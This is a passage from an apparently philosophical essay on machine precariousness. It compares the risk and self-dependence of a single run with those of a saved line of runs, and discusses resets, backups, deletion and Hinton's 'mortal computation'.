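Whether this concern applies depends on how the technology works. A drug that improved the body's ability to repair itself would lower R and leave D high, so people who took it would depend on their own activity as much as we do. A service that stood ready to take over failing organs would lower both measures, but on the view defended here it would only hide the dependence. Replacing tissue with parts that never needed repair would reduce the dependence itself. Only this last change would bring people closer to the condition Stendera describes, and only if it reached nearly all of the body, since someone with a titanium hip still has to breathe to stay alive.

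Stendera also worries that people with much less precarious lives might find it hard to share a world of meaning with others. A difference in risk alone seems unlikely to make this impossible. People in very safe places and people in very dangerous ones differ greatly in their chance of dying this year, and although they may misunderstand one another, they can still talk about food, illness and their children. We have no comparable evidence about people who do not need to maintain their own bodies, because nobody has ever lived that way.

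## Does being able to reset a machine remove its precariousness?

An attendant who refuels a machine in time keeps it from stopping, but an owner usually resets a machine after it has stopped. She loads a stored record of an earlier state into the same machine, or another of the same design, and starts it. Unlike a refuelled machine, which carries on from where it was, the reset machine returns to its last saved state.

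We therefore need to distinguish a run, which is one uninterrupted stretch of activity, from a saved line, which is the series of runs that someone restores from the same stored state. Suppose the fuel-seeking machine starts on Monday, runs dry on Thursday, and starts again on Friday from a record its owner made on Wednesday night. The line so far consists of two runs, and during the second the machine has no memory of Thursday.

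### The run that ends

Suppose the machine's search for fuel fails on 1 day in 100, and there is no attendant. The chance that a run lasts 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so its risk of ending (R) is 0.26. If someone blocks the search, the machine stops on the first evening and that chance falls to zero, so its dependence on its own activity (D) is 0.74. A backup disc in the owner's office changes neither figure, because she uses it only after the run has ended.

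Being able to reset a machine can even put its current run in more danger. An owner with a good backup may send the machine across a flooded road she would otherwise avoid. If she resets a machine that is still working, perhaps to undo something it has learned, she ends the run.

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, imagines two identical AI systems called Mirror and Heir. At fixed intervals, the software around Mirror ends its process and loads its stored state into a new one, so users seem to be talking to the same character throughout. Heir runs without a break, and some of its decisions irreversibly change the resources it will have later. Khadangi thinks this difference affects whether each system could be a conscious subject, but that an unused backup does not directly affect this. Measured by R, each of Mirror's runs is certain to end within one interval,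 even if the character seems safe.

Khadangi also tried such replacements on four openly available language models. In all 12 trials, the new process computed exactly what the old one would have. This is good evidence that we can't detect a reset from a system's behaviour or internal states. But the experiment's rules assumed that the new process doesn't continue the old one, so the results can't support that claim. Khadangi also makes a stricter claim, that even a continuous process falls short if someone outside could replace its state without changing what follows. By that standard, an unused backup might matter, which is hard to reconcile with the example of Mirror and Heir.

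### The line that continues

A saved line ends when no run is active and nobody will start another. Suppose the owner will reset the machine up to ten times. Each reset happens overnight, always works, and returns the machine to its state that morning, with a full tank. The line would then end within 30 days only if the search failed on at least 11 of those days, and the chance of that is less than one in a hundred trillion.

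How much the line depends on searching varies with how long the search is blocked. If someone blocks it for one day, the machine stops that evening, the owner resets it, and the restored machine searches as usual. The line has used up one reset but is otherwise unharmed. If someone blocks the search permanently, the restored machine runs dry the next evening, as does every machine after it, and the line ends after 11 tankfuls.

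| Over 30 days | R | D if the search is blocked for one day | D if the search is blocked for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A run with no attendant** | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| **A run with an attendant** | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| **A saved line with ten resets** | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The attendant here is the same one as before, who fails 1 time in 1,000. With a probability of 97 per cent, he could keep a machine that never searches for fuel running all month without a stop. The resets remove nearly all the risk to the line, but the line still needs its runs to look for fuel.

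The comparison is slightly unfair because the attendant has unlimited fuel and the owner has only ten resets. With only ten cans, the attendant would do no better than the owner. If the owner were willing to reset the machine every evening forever, she could keep the line going without any search, but she would be supplying its fuel one tank at a time, and so doing its upkeep herself.

Resetting Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, which decays quickly, restores its chemicals but not the process that replaces them. If the reaction that makes the key chemicals stops, their concentration falls from 7.57 to the tipping point of 1.76 in 0.73 time units. If an experimenter then resets the concentration to 7.57, it will stay there if the reaction is working again, but otherwise it will fall back to the tipping point in another 0.73 time units. A hundred resets without the reaction would therefore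 gain the cell only 73 time units. Without the reaction, the cell loses about 40 units of concentration per time unit at 7.57, compared with about 2 at 1.76. To hold the cell at 7.57, the experimenter would have to keep replacing chemicals at the higher rate.

A failure can plausibly persist through resets. If the search program already had a fault when the owner saved it, every restored copy will have the same fault. Even a program without a fault may fail again if she returns it to the same state in the same place, since it will probably make the same choices. Resets therefore protect a line of runs well against accidents that are unlikely to recur, but poorly against the loss of the activity that keeps each run going.

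### Is the machine the run or the line?

If the machine is the run, every interruption ends it, even a one-second pause in which nothing is lost. This is hard to accept if a dried-out organism that revives is still the same organism. If the machine is the line, a restored copy continues the old individual even on new hardware, and two copies started at the same moment both continue it. We counted a dividing bacterium as surviving through its descendants, but that did not require its two daughters to be one individual.

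Calling the end of a run a death adds a further assumption. According to *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?* (2009), if life is a process, we can understand death as the irreversible termination of that process. Suppose the machine stops on Monday, and a fire destroys its only backup on Friday. Until the fire, someone could have restarted the machine. If a restart would have continued the same process, the machine died on Friday, although nothing happened to the machine itself that day. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state as one from which no reset brings the agent back, and by that definition the machine also reached its terminal state on Friday. But the run ended on Monday, regardless of what happened to the backup.

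We can measure precariousness without choosing between these views. R and D are well defined for both the run and the line, provided that we say which we mean and do not treat the safety of the line as evidence that the run is safe.

### Why should a run continue?

Froese excludes simulated agents from his account of meaning because someone could rerun them exactly. This suggests an objection to everything said so far about dependence. If someone can always restart a machine, it seems not to matter whether the present run continues, so the machine would have no reason to look for fuel.

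If the restored run is a different individual, the present run gains nothing from the reset. Microbiologists often keep a frozen sample of the bacteria they are growing so that they can start again if the culture dies. Nobody thinks the frozen sample makes sugar any less good for the bacteria in the flask.

If the restored run is the same individual, then stopping interrupted the machine without ending it, much as dormancy interrupts an organism, though the machine may have lost some memories. It will still need fuel as soon as it restarts, and it will end if none of its runs can find any. The reset therefore does not remove the need for the activity, whether the restored run is the same individual or a new one.

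Under the enactive standard of self-maintenance, which Rafiee and Sutton also describe, a run that has to find fuel can fail even if another run follows.

The objection is stronger if we care only about the line, because the line hardly depends on any single run. Similarly, a colony of bacteria needs its members to metabolise but can easily survive losing one. If the line is what has something at stake, one day's search may matter very little to it, even though searching in general matters a great deal.

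### Counting on a reset

The answer also depends on whether "can always start again" means that a reset is available or that it is guaranteed. A reset is available if a stored state exists and someone could use it. The disc holding that state may still stay in a drawer for years, so an available reset lowers the line's risk only as far as someone is likely to use it. A guaranteed reset would be certain to happen, but no real reset is quite that certain, because discs decay and owners go bankrupt or lose interest.

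A machine can count on a reset only if it registers that one is likely and behaves accordingly. It might count on a reset that never comes, or have no information about one that is certain. If the worry is that a machine will stop trying to survive, counting on a reset is the case that matters, because a reset the machine has no information about can't influence what it does.

In one version of Chen and Chen's simulation, the program restored the agents' health after every round. An answer that suited the partner gave an agent about 0.3 rounds more expected life than an unsuitable one immediately after the exchange, but no more at the start of the next. The mortal agents in the simulation chose answers by how much life they would have left at the end of the exchange. If the agents whose health was restored had used the same rule, they would presumably have gone on protecting health that the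 program was about to restore. But they had a different goal, so the experiment does not test this.

Chen and Chen's program also reset only the agents' health and let them keep what they had learned about their partners. Restoring a computer from a backup usually returns its memory to an earlier state and leaves the hardware as it is. The program's resets are therefore more like repairs by a keeper than like restoring a backup.

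Even with a guaranteed reset, the line can lose whatever the machine has learned since the last save. If the owner saves the fuel-seeking machine's state every morning, it loses one day of learning with each failure, or between three and four days a year. If she saves it only every 30 days, it loses an average of about 51 days a year. The lost learning might include the discovery of a new fuel depot.

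A reset also leaves the machine's surroundings unchanged. Depots that have emptied since the last save are still empty, but the restored machine's memory lists them as full. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's birds had the same problem when their memories of hidden food no longer matched the forest. A machine restored from an old backup may therefore be more likely to fail after the reset than before it.

### Copying, pausing and deleting

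Resetting is one of several things that people can do to a computer process but not easily to an animal. Banerjee and Wagner's short paper *Mortal Machines* (2025) asks what mortality means for processes that people can copy, pause, reset or deliberately erase. They presented it at *Mortal Agents in ALIFE*, a workshop at the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2025. They argue that engineered death and forgetting are ethical as well as technical design choices, and that these choices shape an artificial agent's behaviour, creativity and moral status.

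Copying a machine's state leaves the present run as precarious as it was, but it makes the line of runs safer, especially if the copies are kept in different places so that one fire cannot destroy them all.

Pausing a system can show whether it depends on its own activity, but only if the processes of decay continue during the pause. If someone pauses a whole simulation, the simulated agent's hunger stops along with its search for food, so the agent can stay paused indefinitely without starving. The same is true of a glider in the Game of Life when the grid is frozen.

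If someone deletes the only backup of a machine while it is running, the run continues, but the line becomes as precarious as the run. If no run is active, the deletion ends the line. That could well be a serious moral matter if the machine had something to lose, because the deletion would remove the last chance of restarting the machine.

Banerjee and Wagner are surely right that designers' decisions about death can change how an agent behaves, particularly if the agent can take those decisions into account. It is less plausible that deleting a spare copy could raise a working machine's moral status. If the possibility of a reset left the machine with nothing at stake, its owner could give it something at stake by wiping a backup disc in another building. That is as hard to believe as the idea that a better thermostat leaves bacteria with less at stake.

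### Tying a program to its hardware

Designers who want a machine to be mortal could give it a timer. *Synthesizing Methuselah* asks whether they should build an internal shut-off point into an artificial general intelligence that would otherwise not age. One concern is that they would deliberately cause the death of a morally significant being. A timer puts the machine at risk by making the end of its run certain, but it doesn't make the machine depend on its own activity, because nothing the machine does affects when the end comes. If someone kept a copy from before the shut-off, the line could continue through that copy.

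Mortal computation is a more thorough proposal, because it would make the program itself hard to copy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term in 2022. Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) explains that a processor's designers specify a set of basic operations, and any chip that can perform them can run the same programs. Hinton called such programs immortal because the knowledge in them survives when any particular chip is destroyed. He contrasted them with a network that learns to use the peculiarities of one piece of hardware. Its settings are useless on other hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

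Suppose a component on a chip has to produce a signal of strength 1, and it multiplies its setting by a factor that varies slightly with how the chip was made. If the factor is 0.8 on one chip, the network learns a setting of 1.25 there, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. On a chip where the factor is 1.2, the same setting produces a signal of 1.5. A network might tolerate one such error, but probably not errors in most of its components.

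The reason to accept this limitation is efficiency. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), chips can save energy by computing directly with their own physics instead of simulating it digitally, but manufacturing differences then affect the results. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, add that conventional computers use nearly 100 times as much power to move data between the processor and separate memory chips as to do arithmetic on it. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) used Hinton's term within weeks of his paper and presents a learning method that might suit such hardware. The engineering has a longer history. Osman, in *Death and the computer, or AI's mortal materialism*, discusses Hinton's proposal alongside the work of Carver Mead, who was researching brain-inspired chips in the 1980s.

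A mortal computation may be less tied to one chip than the word "mortal" suggests. If engineers measured the second chip's factor, they could correct the setting to about 0.83 and get the right signal. Kleiner describes two ways to read Hinton. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary one that outside programmers do not fully know, so better measurements could make it copyable. On the second, it goes beyond what a standard computer can do. Even on the second reading, engineers might be able to save the settings and load them back into the same chip, for example after it had learned something harmful. So mortal computation prevents a line from surviving the loss of its hardware, but it does not necessarily prevent every reset.

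Making it impossible to move a program to another chip would restore precariousness mainly in the risk sense, and mainly for the saved line, which could then last no longer than the chip. But a mortal network on a chip in a locked, air-conditioned room may do nothing to keep the chip working. In that case its dependence on its own activity (D) is zero, and if technicians look after the room well, its risk of ending (R) is low too.

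Kleiner's argument shows that mortality in this sense is very different from self-maintenance. He argues that if consciousness is a computation, and some animal that cannot run computer programs is conscious, then consciousness must be a mortal computation. This is because any system that runs a program must be able to perform the program's basic operations, and such an animal cannot. The argument does not require the animal to be in danger or to keep itself alive. Kleiner also allows that an ordinary computer might somehow realise a mortal computation.

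Ororbia and Friston require much more of a mortal computer than a program that nobody can copy. It must have a boundary with its surroundings, need certain conditions to persist, such as not overheating, and seek out the resources it needs. They also expect its parts to be able to repair themselves. A machine like this could have a high D, because it might fail without its own efforts. But the high D would come from its self-maintenance, which engineers could also build into a machine whose program anyone could copy. If the designers merely stipulated the conditions, as in a simulation with an energy counter, the dependence would again rest on a rule.

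Ororbia and Friston also treat finitude itself as one of the things that gives life purpose, which is close to Jonas's view of mortality. This makes it easy to assume that a computer that can die must also keep itself alive. Ororbia again joins the two in his contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), where he calls for AI that is both "survival-oriented" and "substrate-dependent". But a machine can have either property without the other. The fuel-seeking machine works to survive, even though its owner could have many copies of the program it runs. A network tied to a single chip can do nothing to survive and still be impossible to copy.
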